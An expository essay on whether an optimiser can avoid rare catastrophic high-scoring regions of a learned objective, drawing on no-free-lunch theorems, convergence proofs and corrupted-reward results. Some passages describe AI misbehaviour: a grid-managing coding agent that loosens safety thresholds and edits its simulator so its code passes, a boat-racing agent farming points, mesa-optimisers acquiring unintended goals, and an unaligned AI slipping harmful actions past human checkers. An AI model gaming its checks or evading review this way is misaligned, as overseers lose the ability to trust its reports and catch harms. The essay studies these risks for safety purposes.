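# Can an optimiser be guaranteed to avoid rare catastrophic regions of a learned objective?

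## The problem: high scores in rare, catastrophic places

An optimiser is a procedure that searches a set of options for one with a high score. In machine learning the score often comes from a learned objective, a scoring function that engineers fit to data because they cannot write down everything they want. The most familiar example is the reward model. People compare pairs of a language model's answers, a neural network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its prediction becomes the score that later training tries to raise. The fit is never perfect, and a learned objective can be right about nearly every option but badly wrong about a handful. If that handful is dangerous and also has the highest scores, an effective optimiser will return one of them. Researchers disagree about whether a cleverer search, more restarts or more testing could guarantee that this does not happen.

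### Options, scores and hazards

Let X be the domain, the set of everything the optimiser could choose: answers to a question, plans for a factory, settings of a network's weights. The learned objective L gives each option x a number L(x). The true value U(x) is how good the option really is by the designers' lights. L only approximates it, and nobody can usually compute it (if they could, they would optimise U instead). The hazardous region H is the set of options whose true value falls below some catastrophic level c:

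H = {x in X : U(x) < c}

L does not appear in that definition. An option belongs to H because of what it would do, whatever score it gets.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines catastrophe as performance below a chosen threshold c, which lies somewhere between the performance levels of two agents that don't know what the designers want. The first also knows nothing about the world, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The second knows the world perfectly and pursues a goal unrelated to the designers' wishes, which tends to end far worse.

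Rarity, written ε, is the probability that one draw from a base distribution lands in H. The base distribution is the distribution of options before any selection by score, such as uniform sampling or the raw outputs of an untuned model. A value for ε means little unless we know the base distribution. A plan that uniform sampling would hit once in a million draws may be common among the outputs of a model trained on text full of such plans.

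A robot experiment has all of these pieces. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, sampled short arm movements from a trained control model, scored each in a physics simulator with deliberate errors, and carried out the top scorer in a simulated workspace. The movements make up X, and the control model supplies the base distribution. The faulty simulator supplies L, and the same simulator without the errors stands in for U. Movements that touch a simulated human hand are a mild version of H.

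### A fitted score and an acquired goal

Besides the reward model, "learned objective" can mean an objective that a trained network itself pursues. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers a trained network that internally compares candidate plans and picks those that do well by some standard. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser and its standard the mesa-objective. This standard emerges in training because it gives good results on the training tasks, without any programmer choosing it. In the paper's toy example, an agent learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards in those mazes, so only testing the agent in a maze with blue doors and other red objects can show which goal it acquired.

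The same mathematics applies to both uses. With a reward model, L is the model's score and the optimiser is a training run or a selection step. With an acquired goal, L is the mesa-objective, X is the set of plans the network considers, and the optimiser is the network. In practice, engineers can query a reward model on any option, but they have to infer an acquired goal, either from inputs and outputs alone (a black-box test) or from the network's weights and internal activity as well (a white-box test). The case of acquired goals also rests on a less settled premise, since Hubinger and colleagues called the conditions that produce mesa-optimisers very poorly understood.

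### Three failures that need different cures

A local optimum is an option that scores higher than its neighbours, while the global optimum has the highest score in the whole domain. A search that only moves to higher scores stops at the first local optimum it reaches, which may score well below the global optimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) calls this shortfall in training "optimisation error", meaning the gap between the model that a training run returns and the best fit to the training data that it could have returned. More computing time, a better method and restarting from different points all tend to shrink this gap.

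Even a search that finds the highest-scoring option can fail, because that option can lie in H. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that manages the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for code that passes simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds, then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. A weak agent poses little danger here because it would struggle to get even one change accepted. Better optimisation makes this failure worse, because it gets closer to the best score without bringing L any closer to U.

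*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) works out an exact case with five possible outputs. The output with the highest score has a true reward of only 0.10 and a base probability of 0.005. When the system draws several outputs and keeps the top scorer, average true reward rises from 0.3085 with one draw to a peak of about 0.680 with eight, then falls towards 0.10 as the number of draws grows. A designer who tested the system with five draws and then with eight would conclude that more search is better.

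That decline is not inevitable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true reward can change as selection gets stronger, including steady improvement. In the robot experiment, going from one candidate movement to 75 raised the share of episodes that the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, averaged over all tasks and all the simulator errors. With a faultless simulator, the share was 49.8%. The reversals appeared in particular tasks, which Khattar and colleagues selected because they showed the effect. In one group, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Harder search does harm when the top of the ranking lies in H and the search is strong enough to reach it, but it may well help before that point.

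Finally, the search itself may do harm, because trying an option can be dangerous. A chemist who varies a reaction by trial and error can cause an explosion before finding the best recipe, whatever score L gives the explosive mixture. The robot system avoids this problem by trying its candidates only in simulation. Hubinger and colleagues recognise the risk, noting that a network with the wrong goal could behave badly during training as well as after it. Better optimisation can lower or raise the risk, depending on whether it needs fewer trials or searches more exhaustively.

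### How strong a guarantee

Guarantees can be certain, probabilistic or asymptotic, and these differ greatly in strength. A certain guarantee holds in every case its assumptions allow. It is usually a certificate, meaning a proof that a stated property holds at every point of a stated domain. A probabilistic guarantee allows a stated chance of failure, such as one in a thousand. An asymptotic guarantee holds only in the limit of endless search, so it doesn't cover the result of a search that stops.

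Neumaier's lecture slides, *Complete search for constrained global optimization*, grade search methods by the guarantees they give. With a complete method, the user knows after a finite time that the result is within a set tolerance of the best possible score, provided the arithmetic is exact. A rigorous method also controls rounding errors. Multi-start, which runs a local search from many random starting points and keeps the highest-scoring result, is only asymptotically complete, because the user cannot know when it has found the global optimum.

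The proviso about arithmetic matters in practice. Neumaier reports that in 2002 the commercial solver CPLEX 8.0 and all but one of the comparable programs he tried failed to solve a 20-variable problem with small whole-number coefficients. CPLEX returned the result that the problem had no solution, although it has one that is easy to check.

All of these grades concern L. If the global optimum of L lies in H, a method certain to find the optimum is certain to return a catastrophe. A guarantee of safety must concern H, so it needs information about H besides the score.

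### One plan in a million

Suppose an optimiser faces 10^9 candidate plans, of which 1,000 are catastrophic, and those 1,000 score higher than all the others. A plan sampled uniformly at random is catastrophic with probability ε = 1,000 / 10^9 = 10^-6. The optimiser draws N plans independently and keeps the one with the highest score. This procedure is called best-of-N, and language-model developers like it because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, it requires no extra training.

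One draw misses H with probability 1 − ε. The draws are independent, so all N of them miss with probability (1 − ε)^N. The chance of meeting at least one catastrophic plan is what remains:

1 − (1 − ε)^N

For small ε, this probability is very close to 1 − e^(−εN), so it depends almost entirely on εN, the average number of catastrophic plans in the sample.

| Draws N | Average number of catastrophic plans drawn | Chance of at least one |
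|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10^6 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 3×10^6 | 3 | 95.0% |

Three million draws cover at most 0.3% of the plans, so an optimiser can see only a tiny fraction of the domain and still have a 95% chance of reaching H.

Every catastrophic plan outscores every safe one, so the optimiser returns a catastrophic plan whenever the sample contains one. The formula therefore also gives the chance of that outcome. At N = 1,000, this chance is almost 1,000 times the chance for one unselected draw. This factor is the density ratio, which is how many times more likely an option becomes after selection than it was under the base distribution. Best-of-N cannot raise it above N, because the chance that at least one of N draws lands in H is at most Nε.

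The bound gives a probabilistic guarantee. An engineer who stops at 1,000 draws gets a safe plan 99.9% of the time, without knowing which plans are dangerous. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same observation about plain random draws from a trusted distribution, where the probability of a large error stays low even without an estimate of U at any single point. But the risk accumulates over repeated searches. A thousand searches of 1,000 draws each add up to a million draws, and the chance that at least one search ends in catastrophe is again 63%.

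The example assumes that plans are drawn at random and that the catastrophic ones score highest. An optimiser that follows the slope of L might reach the top plans in far fewer steps, or never reach them if no slope leads up to them. If the catastrophic plans were instead scattered randomly through the ranking, the winning plan would be catastrophic with probability 10^-6 however large N became.

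### Why the top of the ranking might be dangerous

The best-known argument for expecting hazards among the highest-scoring options is called edge instantiation. Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, an article in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, hypothesises that for most goals people might write down or teach, the highest-scoring option lies at what people would consider a weird edge of the space of options. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a reason, quoted in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*. When an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system that optimises it will often set the others to extreme values, because it can sacrifice anything the score leaves out for a slightly higher score.

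Arbital illustrates this with an early proposal by Bill Hibbard to train AI systems to make people smile. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the true maximum would be a universe full of microscopic smiley faces, because the score depends on the number of faces and not their size. Patching the objective to prevent one failure tends to lead to another. For example, a machine told to fill a cauldron floods the workshop, and if it is then forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds helpers to move the water.

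Another reason, when the objective L is fitted to data, is that the data has corrected it least on rare options. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimisation drives outputs into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where the score stops tracking quality.

None of this proves that the top of a given ranking is hazardous. The Alignment Forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* objects that Russell's claim is "not immediately obvious" when the target is modest. An AI that wants as many widgets as possible gains from taking over the world, but one that wants 15 widgets could apparently just make them. The post then partly withdraws this objection, because random events disturb production. An AI that wants exactly 15 widgets therefore still gains from unusual control, which lets it reduce the variation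 to an unusually low level.

An option can also be bizarre without being disastrous. Marklund and colleagues grant that most of the reward hacking (the exploitation of flaws in a score) in earlier literature was benign. Edge instantiation is a reason to expect the top-scoring option to be strange, but whether that option belongs to H depends on what the score omits and how much power the option carries. The billion-plan example is, by assumption, the worst case for both.

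### The rival answers

One view is that no search can rule out H without information about the whole domain. This view draws on the no-free-lunch theorems, which state that all search methods do equally well on average over every possible objective. A more hopeful view is that known structure, such as a limit on how fast a function can change between neighbouring options, allows proofs about untried options. Others hold that enough random starts will get a search out of any bad region. The remaining proposal is to search less hard, because strong search turns up "siren worlds", futures that look splendid to the evaluator but are dreadful. Maier and colleagues therefore call for a principled limit on optimisation.

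## The case that no search can exclude such regions

A search method queries L by proposing an option and receiving its score. If queries are its only source of information, the scores need not reveal anything about untried options. Mathematicians have made this point in two ways. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no method beats any other when performance is averaged over many possible objectives. The density theorems show, without averaging, that any method that leaves part of the domain unvisited will fail on some particular objective.

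### Averaging over every objective

Wolpert and Macready published the best-known no-free-lunch theorem in 1997. Take a finite domain X, a finite set Y of possible scores, and a search method that never queries the same option twice. After m queries, the method has received a sequence s of m scores. For any two methods a and b and any sequence s,

Σ P(s | L, m, a) = Σ P(s | L, m, b)

where each sum runs over every possible function L from X to Y. If all objectives are equally likely, every method therefore has the same chance of receiving any given sequence of scores. A measure of performance that depends only on those scores, such as the best score so far, must come out the same on average too.

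The proof counts the objectives that produce the sequence s. Suppose first that the method is deterministic, so its first query is always the same option and each later query depends only on the scores so far. An objective produces s only if it gives the first option the first score in s. That score determines the second query, whose answer must be the second score in s, and so on. After m queries, the value of L is fixed at m options and free at the other |X| − m, where |X| is the number of options. Exactly |Y|^(|X| − m) objectives therefore produce s, whichever method is used. A randomised method is equivalent to choosing a deterministic one at random, so the equality holds for it as well.

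For example, if there are three options and each scores 0 or 1, there are eight possible objectives. One method always queries option 1 and then option 2. Another queries option 1, then option 2 if the first score was 0 or option 3 if it was 1. Under either method, each of the four possible score sequences (00, 01, 10 and 11) arises from exactly two of the eight objectives, so adapting to the first score gains nothing.

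### A needle among a billion plans

Now suppose that exactly one option is catastrophic, that it is equally likely to be any of them, and that an inspector recognises it on sight. The last assumption makes the search easier, because a score from L does not reveal what an option would do (a separate no-free-lunch theorem covers agents whose rewards may be corrupted). Until the inspector finds the catastrophic option, every query gets the same answer, "not this one". The search method therefore has nothing to adapt to, and its first m queries could be listed in advance. The chance that the catastrophic option is on that list is m/|X| for every method, whether it follows a grid, picks at random or imitates evolution.

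In the example with 10^9 plans, 1,000 of them catastrophic, a million distinct queries cover a thousandth of the domain. If the catastrophic plans are equally likely to be anywhere, the queries miss each one with probability 0.999, and miss all 1,000 with probability of about 0.999^1000, or 36.8%. Random draws give almost exactly the same probability, and no order of queries improves on it.

On average, the first catastrophic plan turns up at query (10^9 + 1)/1,001 = 999,001, because the 1,000 catastrophic plans divide any order of querying into 1,001 stretches of equal average length. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, point out that such averages can be calculated wherever the theorem applies. Certainty requires far more queries. An inspector who knows that there are 1,000 catastrophic plans may need 999,999,001 queries to find one, and showing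 that there are none takes all 10^9.

An optimiser has the same odds of finding the hazard as the inspector only if the scores give it no help. If the scores lead towards the hazard, the optimiser can follow them, while the inspector has no such guide.

### Objectives with structure

Schumacher, Vose and Whitley sharpened the no-free-lunch theorem in 2001 by proving that all methods perform equally well on average over a class of equally likely objectives if and only if the class is closed under permutation. A permutation φ shuffles the options, turning an objective L into the shuffled version L_φ(x) = L(φ(x)). *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) defines a class as closed under permutation if it contains every shuffled version of each of its members.

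Closure is enough because it leaves no information about where the remaining scores lie. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) explains that even if a searcher knows how many untested options have each score, every way of distributing those scores among them is equally likely. The needle problem, for example, contains only |X| objectives, a tiny fraction of all possible ones, but the class is closed because moving the needle always produces another member.

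Igel and Toussaint argue in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* that the problems people meet in practice rarely form closed classes. They also showed that closed classes are a negligible share of all possible classes. With ten options and two scores, there are 2^1024 classes of objectives, and only 2,048 of them are closed. This count is weak evidence by itself, because it treats every class as equally probable, and real problems aren't drawn that way. A better reason to doubt that practical classes are closed is that practical objectives usually give similar scores to similar options. Shuffling the options of a smooth, hill-shaped objective turns it into noise, and a class that contains the original objective but not the noise isn't closed.

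The objection applies to learned objectives. A reward model with ten billion parameters of 16 bits each can represent at most 2^(1.6×10^11) different scoring functions. Suppose the options are strings of 300 bits, and one such model gives a high score to half of them and a low score to the rest. Shuffling those scores among the strings gives roughly 2^(2^300) different functions. Since 2^300 is about 2×10^90, a model of this size can represent almost none of them.

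*Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) describes another exception to the theorem. The theorem does not cover programs that query the same option twice, as real search programs may. This exception does not help an inspector find hazards, because a repeated query never reveals a new one.

There has been a longer argument about continuous domains. *Free Lunch or No Free Lunch* (2012) reports that Auger and Teytaud concluded in 2010 that the theorem fails there, and demonstrated a method that reaches the optimum of a simple bowl-shaped function in two dimensions in four steps. In *Continuous Lunches Are Not Free*, Vose (2015) replies that their conclusion depends on an extra requirement that the functions be measurable, which roughly means that the set of options with scores in a given range must have a well-defined volume. Vose and two colleagues had already proved that, without this requirement, a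 no-free-lunch theorem holds for domains of any size. Vose is right about the theorem, but Auger and Teytaud have the stronger case in practice, because the requirement is mild and any objective that a neural network computes will meet it.

AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI safety to newcomers, concludes that the theorems are often irrelevant to practical AI design because our universe has a great deal of exploitable structure. This is a good answer to the claim the article addresses, that the theorems show general intelligence is impossible. It is less reassuring about hazards, because where the theorems don't apply, some methods outperform others on average, but nothing guarantees that any of them finds every hazard.

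### The bump argument

Vazquez and Bect (2007), in *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm*, cite a theorem from a 1989 book by Törn and Žilinskas that needs no assumption about which objectives are likely. The theorem applies when the domain is a closed, bounded region of d-dimensional space and the objective L is continuous, so that a small enough change in the option makes only a small change in the score. A method converges if the best score it has found approaches the highest score in the domain. The theorem states that a method converges on every continuous objective if and only if, on every continuous objective, its queries become dense, meaning that they eventually come arbitrarily close to every point of the domain.

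One half of the proof relies on continuity. If the queries are dense, some of them come very close to the global optimum, so their scores are nearly as high.

For the other half, suppose that there is a continuous objective L on which the queries are not dense. Then they never enter some ball of radius r around some point z. Let M be the highest value of L, and build a second objective by adding a bump inside that ball:

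L'(x) = L(x) + h · max(0, 1 − |x − z|/r), with h = M − L(z) + 1

The bump peaks at z, falls to zero at the edge of the ball, and stays zero outside it. L' is therefore continuous, and its value at z is M + 1. When the method searches L', its first query is the same as before and lies outside the ball, so it gets the same score. Its second query is therefore also the same, and so is every later one. The method never enters the ball, so the best score it finds is at most M, although the true maximum is at least M + 1.

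A method that converges on every continuous objective must eventually query a point in every ball in the domain. If H contains even a tiny ball, the method will therefore query an option in H, however low its score. This is harmless if a query is only a calculation, but a chemist who runs every recipe the method queries would eventually cause the explosion.

Even sophisticated methods must meet this requirement. Vazquez and Bect studied expected improvement, a method that treats the objective as a random surface and makes the next query wherever it predicts the largest average gain over the best score so far. They proved convergence for a broad family of surfaces by showing that the queries become dense, even though the method appears to avoid hopeless areas. In 2007, after finding a serious gap in an earlier proof, they left open whether the method converges on all continuous functions.

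### After finitely many queries

A finite search always leaves some ball unvisited. Suppose a tester measures the true value U exactly at m options and finds them all safe. Subtracting a bump from U inside an unvisited ball, deep enough to take the ball's centre below the catastrophic level c, gives a function that is still continuous and agrees with every measurement but contains a hazard. Measurements and continuity alone therefore cannot establish that no hazard exists, however large m is. If L also has an upward bump in the same ball, the hazard can become the global optimum of L.

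In practice, a bump in U is harder to rule out than a bump in L. The engineers have no program to inspect for U, but L is their own program, so they don't have to treat it as a black box. They can inspect its weights and may be able to prove something about how it behaves between queries.

The gaps between queries can also be large. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a ball of radius 0.22 has a volume of less than 6.8×10^-7, so balls of that size around a million queries fill at most 68% of the cube. Some option must therefore lie at least 0.22 from every query, which is more than a fifth of the length of a side. The search could miss a hazardous region there even if the region were not narrow.

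*Uncomputability of Global Optima for Nonconvex Functions in the Oracle Model* (Lakshmanan, 2024) claims that no program with only query access to a continuous function can be guaranteed to stop with an answer close to the global optimum, even with unlimited time. It also claims that no such program can decide whether a given local optimum is global. The paper is a single-author preprint with very brief proofs, but the bump argument directly supports its main claim. If a program stops after m queries on L, adding a tall enough bump in an unvisited ball gives a function L' on which the program makes the same queries and returns the same answer, which is now wrong.

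A plain grid search that keeps getting finer converges to the optimum, as Lakshmanan notes. But without additional information, its user cannot tell whether the solution is close enough after a given number of steps. Törn calls this "a very crucial point" in the lecture slides *Global Optimization*.

### Slopes and chance do not help

Many search methods use more than scores. Training a neural network, for example, uses gradients, which give the direction in which the objective changes fastest. Stephens and Baritompa published a theorem in 1998 that rules out any general guarantee that gradients will reveal a peak before the search reaches it.

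The theorem covers all local information, which Lovison's *Global Search Perspectives for Multiobjective Optimization* defines as anything that depends only on how the function behaves at, and arbitrarily near, the queried points. This includes gradients, curvatures and anything calculated from them, such as a smooth curve fitted through all the scores. The theorem applies to any "sufficiently rich" class of functions, meaning that for any function in the class, and any choice of point, small neighbourhood around it and value, the class contains another function that takes that value at the point and matches the first function outside the neighbourhood. To be sure of reaching the optimum of every function in such a class, a deterministic method must again make dense queries on every function. The proof is the bump argument with a smoother bump, which leaves all the local information at the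 queried points unchanged.

Infinitely smooth functions form a sufficiently rich class, as do functions whose steepness has an unknown limit, so neither property alone is protection. A known numerical limit is different because it rules out bumps that are too tall for their width. Lovison heads this discussion "Global optimization requires global information", and a known limit across the whole domain is such information.

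Dense queries also accumulate around every point, good or bad, so a method with this guarantee can never narrow its search to the area near the optimum and must keep querying some poor options for ever.

Lovison extends the theorem to problems with several objectives, where the aim is to find the best trade-offs among them. The proof works by raising all the objectives together inside one unvisited ball. An engineer who adds a second learned score for safety therefore faces the same difficulty if they can only query that score.

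The argument for random methods is slightly different. Suppose the domain contains K balls that don't overlap. A method that makes m queries can enter at most m of them, so its chance of entering a ball, averaged over all K, is at most m/K. The method therefore enters at least one of the balls with probability at most m/K, and we place the bump in that ball. The method behaves on L' exactly as it does on L until it enters the ball, so it finds the bump with probability at most m/K. With a million queries and a billion balls, this probability is at most 0.1%.

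This resembles the m/|X| of the needle problem, but that was an average over objectives, whereas here there is, for every method, a particular continuous objective on which it does this badly. We can also make the chance of success as small as we like by increasing K.

### Convergence with probability one

Random search can still offer an asymptotic guarantee. Solis and Wets (1981), in *Minimization by Random Search Techniques*, gave two conditions that are enough for one. First, the method must never exchange its best option for a worse one. It must also have no chance of missing any region A of positive volume for ever. If μ_k(A) is the probability that draw k lands in A, this second requirement is

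(1 − μ_0(A)) × (1 − μ_1(A)) × (1 − μ_2(A)) × … = 0

Under these conditions, the probability that the method holds a nearly optimal option tends to one. Let A be the set of nearly optimal options. Once the method enters A, it never leaves, and the chance that the first k draws all miss A is at most the product of the first k factors, which tends to zero as k grows.

The guarantee does not cover hazards of zero volume. Solis and Wets give the example of minimising a function equal to x² everywhere except at x = 1, where its value is −10. The method will never find the true minimum unless it happens to test exactly x = 1. They therefore define the target so that isolated exceptions don't count, which would exclude a catastrophe confined to a single point in a continuous domain. But if H has positive volume, the condition on missed regions applies to it, and the search is certain to draw from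 H eventually.

The guarantee doesn't provide a stopping rule either. If every draw had at least a known probability p of landing among the nearly optimal options, then ln β / ln(1 − p) draws would reduce the chance of failure to at most β. Solis and Wets observe that p is seldom known in problems that need random search. They conclude that the search for a good stopping rule "seems doomed to fail", citing Dixon's version of the bump argument, in which some square always remains unsampled and a smooth function can be redrawn inside it to place the global minimum there.

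A score that has stopped rising is poor evidence that nothing higher exists, though even specialists have treated it as proof. *A New Scope and Domain Measure Comparison Method for Global Convergence Analysis* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) compares two studies of particle swarm optimisation, a method in which a group of candidate solutions moves around the domain. The studies reach opposite conclusions about whether the method is sure to find the global optimum. According to Luo and colleagues, the favourable study proved only that the best score so far settles down. That is true of any method that keeps its best result, provided the scores have an upper limit. They also argue that a method whose candidates all settle near fixed positions cannot guarantee the global optimum, because it has stopped exploring.

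### How long random search takes

Noonan and Zhigljavsky (2022), in *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence*, examine how fast random search reaches its target in practice. If each independent draw lands in a region B with probability P(B), then hitting B at least once with probability 1 − γ takes about

−ln γ / P(B)

draws when P(B) is small. For the billion plans, a 99% chance of seeing a catastrophic one takes about 4.6 million draws, which is quite manageable. The difficulty comes from the way P(B) shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. The table applies the formula to a ball of radius 0.1 that lies wholly inside a cube with sides of length 1.

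| Dimensions | Share of the cube inside the ball | Draws for a 90% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.42% | 550 |
| 10 | 2.6×10^-10 | 9×10^9 |
| 20 | 2.6×10^-22 | 9×10^21 |
| 100 | 2.4×10^-140 | 10^140 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because in high dimensions much of a ball around a typical point lies outside the cube, leaving less of it for the draws to hit. Noonan and Zhigljavsky find that the classical estimates, which leave this out, are far too favourable for realistic numbers of draws.

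Methods that concentrate on promising areas can be even slower in the worst case. One common method makes draw number j uniformly over the whole domain with probability 1/j and otherwise searches where earlier results look good. This satisfies the conditions for convergence, but the average number of uniform draws among the first n is only about ln n. Collecting the 550 uniform draws that the three-dimensional case requires therefore takes about e^550 draws in total, which Noonan and Zhigljavsky put at about 10^238. Their calculation assumes that the focused draws never hit the target, as happens when the scores elsewhere contain no information about its location.

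Noonan and Zhigljavsky tested whether spreading the points more evenly would help. Beyond small dimensions, Sobol sequences, the most widely used evenly spaced point sets, gave a negligible gain over random points. Drawing from a well-chosen part of the cube worked much better than drawing from all of it. Their goal, however, was to come close to most points of the cube, leaving a stated fraction uncovered. That goal is sensible when searching for a good option but poorly suited to showing that no bad option exists, because the hazard may lie in the uncovered part.

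A cube only roughly represents what a language model can produce. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. Many of these are gibberish, and many others differ only trivially from each other. Still, no inspection that treats each answer as a separate case can cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

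### Is the worst case too easy?

A reply credited to the alignment researcher David Dalrymple, in the discussion under the Alignment Forum post *Worst case thinking in AI alignment*, reverses the no-free-lunch argument. On this view, solving problems under worst-case assumptions is trivially easy, because a brute-force search through every option is already optimal by that standard. Progress then requires asking the harder question of how well methods do on average over the cases people care about.

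The technical point is correct. In the needle problem, any method that never repeats a query may have to check all |X| options to find the needle, so checking them in order is as good as any other method. Checking every option is sometimes practical. At a thousand plans a second, an inspector could check all 10^9 plans in under twelve days and then certify that none was catastrophic, provided they could recognise one that was.

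Another participant in the discussion objected that people want an acceptable result, and that the best achievable worst case is usually unacceptable. The reply conceded this. Doing as well as possible in the worst case is usually easier than doing as well as possible on average, but meeting a fixed standard is harder in the worst case than on average. In machine learning, meeting one in the worst case is typically impossible. A guarantee against H is a fixed standard of this kind, because it has to hold for every option the optimiser might return. Dalrymple's argument therefore doesn't make the guarantee easier to obtain, but it does show that an impossibility proof about the worst case reveals little about how hard safety is to achieve in any particular problem.

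A fair objection to the bump argument is that it assumes an adversary. It places the bump after seeing where the method failed to look, and there is no reason to expect that in nature. The post distinguishes situations in which something is "optimizing against" the people running the checks from those in which most of the available options happen to be bad. In its example of the former, ten clever humans examine an unaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden dangers. The AI will probably find a harmful action that all ten miss, even though such actions are only a small part of the possibilities.

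An ordinary optimiser of L is not adversarial, but it does select the highest score, even in places the testers never looked. So whether the worst case is the right model depends on how the errors in L relate to its high scores, and no theorem about unrestricted functions can settle that. It also depends on what the engineers know besides the scores. If they know how fast U can change, each safe measurement shows that a whole ball of neighbouring options is safe, and brute-force search becomes a finite task even in a continuous domain. The number of balls needed still grows with dimension at least as fast as the table suggests.

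## Why a learned objective can be accurate on average and catastrophic at its maximum

A complete search of the 10^9 plans would certainly find the global optimum of L. Whether the engineers should want that plan depends on L's error on it, and a low average error is very weak evidence about the error on any single plan.

### Average error and regret

Give every plan a true value between 0 and 1. Let the values of the safe plans spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, and let the 1,000 catastrophic plans have a value of 0. Suppose L scores every safe plan exactly right but gives each catastrophic plan a 1. Its average error is

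1,000 × 1 / 10^9 = 10^-6

and its correlation with U is about 0.99999. An engineer who compares L with U on 100,000 random plans has a 90% chance of finding no error at all. The 1,000 highest-scoring plans are nevertheless all catastrophic.

Regret measures what an optimiser loses. It is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the option chosen, which here is 0.9. To relate it to error, let x* be the option with the highest true value, x' the option with the highest score, and e(x) the size of L's error at x. Then

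U(x*) − U(x') = [U(x*) − L(x*)] + [L(x*) − L(x')] + [L(x') − U(x')] ≤ e(x*) + e(x')

because the middle bracket cannot be positive. A limit on the error at every single option therefore limits regret as well. If no error exceeds 0.05, regret cannot exceed 0.1.

A limit δ on the average error gives a far weaker guarantee, because the errors at x* and x' can add up to the total error in the whole domain, |X| × δ. In the example this is 1,000, on a scale with a maximum of 1. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 from this limit alone, the engineers would need an average error of 10^-10. If they measure the average over training data, the limit on the sum of the two errors becomes δ/p, where p is the lower of the probabilities of x* and x' in that data. Optimisation often picks an x' that was rare in the data, which makes p tiny.

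*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) rejects the natural-looking assumption that the observed reward is never wrong by more than a small amount, because it fails in all the paper's examples. In one, a boat-racing program collected a high score by circling in a lagoon and lost every race.

### When any score might be false

Their paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. Every state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns the true reward into the observed one. The agent sees only the observed reward. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. The observed reward corresponds to L and the true reward to U, though this agent can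 distrust what it observes.

Everitt and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem for this setting. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no policy (a rule for choosing actions) has a worst-case regret below half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which a state with true reward r has true reward 1 − r instead, and a different corruption function leaves the observed rewards as they were. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it collects a total true reward of G over t steps in the original, it collects t − G in the mirror image. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could collect in the original. The highest total in the mirror image is then t − m, and the agent's two regrets add up to

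(M − G) + [(t − m) − (t − G)] = M − m

So at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Applying this to the world with the largest M − m gives the theorem.

The robot gains nothing by leaving the shower to bake cakes, because the reward for cakes might be the false one. Everitt and colleagues call the theorem unsurprising, since allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between the observed and true rewards.

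Their next theorem is more troubling because it allows only two corrupt states. The agent can also reach any state and stay there, and high true rewards are plentiful. Even so, in some classes of worlds its worst-case regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 10^9 such states, that limit is 0.999999999.

The result holds even for an agent that treats observed reward purely as evidence about true reward. After seeing every state, such an agent settles on one it prefers. But its observations are also consistent with a world in which that state has the lowest true reward, the state that looked worst has a true reward of 1, and only those two states are corrupt.

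The argument depends on the agent seeing a state's reward only from that state, so that no other observation can contradict a false reading. Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that get feedback about one state while in another. If at most q states are corrupt, a majority vote among more than 2q independent viewpoints on a state gives its true reward. A single viewpoint that the designers know is uncorrupted, such as a careful human evaluation in the laboratory, is also enough. Under these conditions the agent learns every true reward in finite expected time, and its average regret falls to zero.

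This remedy suits faulty sensors better than faulty reward models. In the theorem, an observation is false because of the state the agent is in when it observes. A reward model's error usually comes from the option being judged, and an answer that deceives human raters will deceive them in the laboratory too. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that handling a supervisor's misjudgements probably requires different assumptions. Their proof also lets the agent explore every state at random and assumes that it can always return, which may be impossible after a real catastrophe. Another partial remedy they propose is for the agent to pick at random among high-scoring states.

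### One wrong score is enough

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, examine how closely L would have to agree with U to avoid this. They assume that training guarantees that L and U differ on at most a share β of all states of the world, which is more than any real training method can promise. They call L a catastrophic proxy if, for every optimiser and every starting distribution that gives each state some chance, the expected true value falls to that of the worst state as optimisation grows without limit.

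If U is not constant and no state has a true value of 1, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when β is at least 1/|X|. In that case, L can equal U everywhere except at the worst state, which L scores as 1. That state is then the only one with the highest score, so every optimiser approaches it, even though only one of the |X| scores is wrong. If β is below 1/|X|, no score can be wrong, so L equals U.

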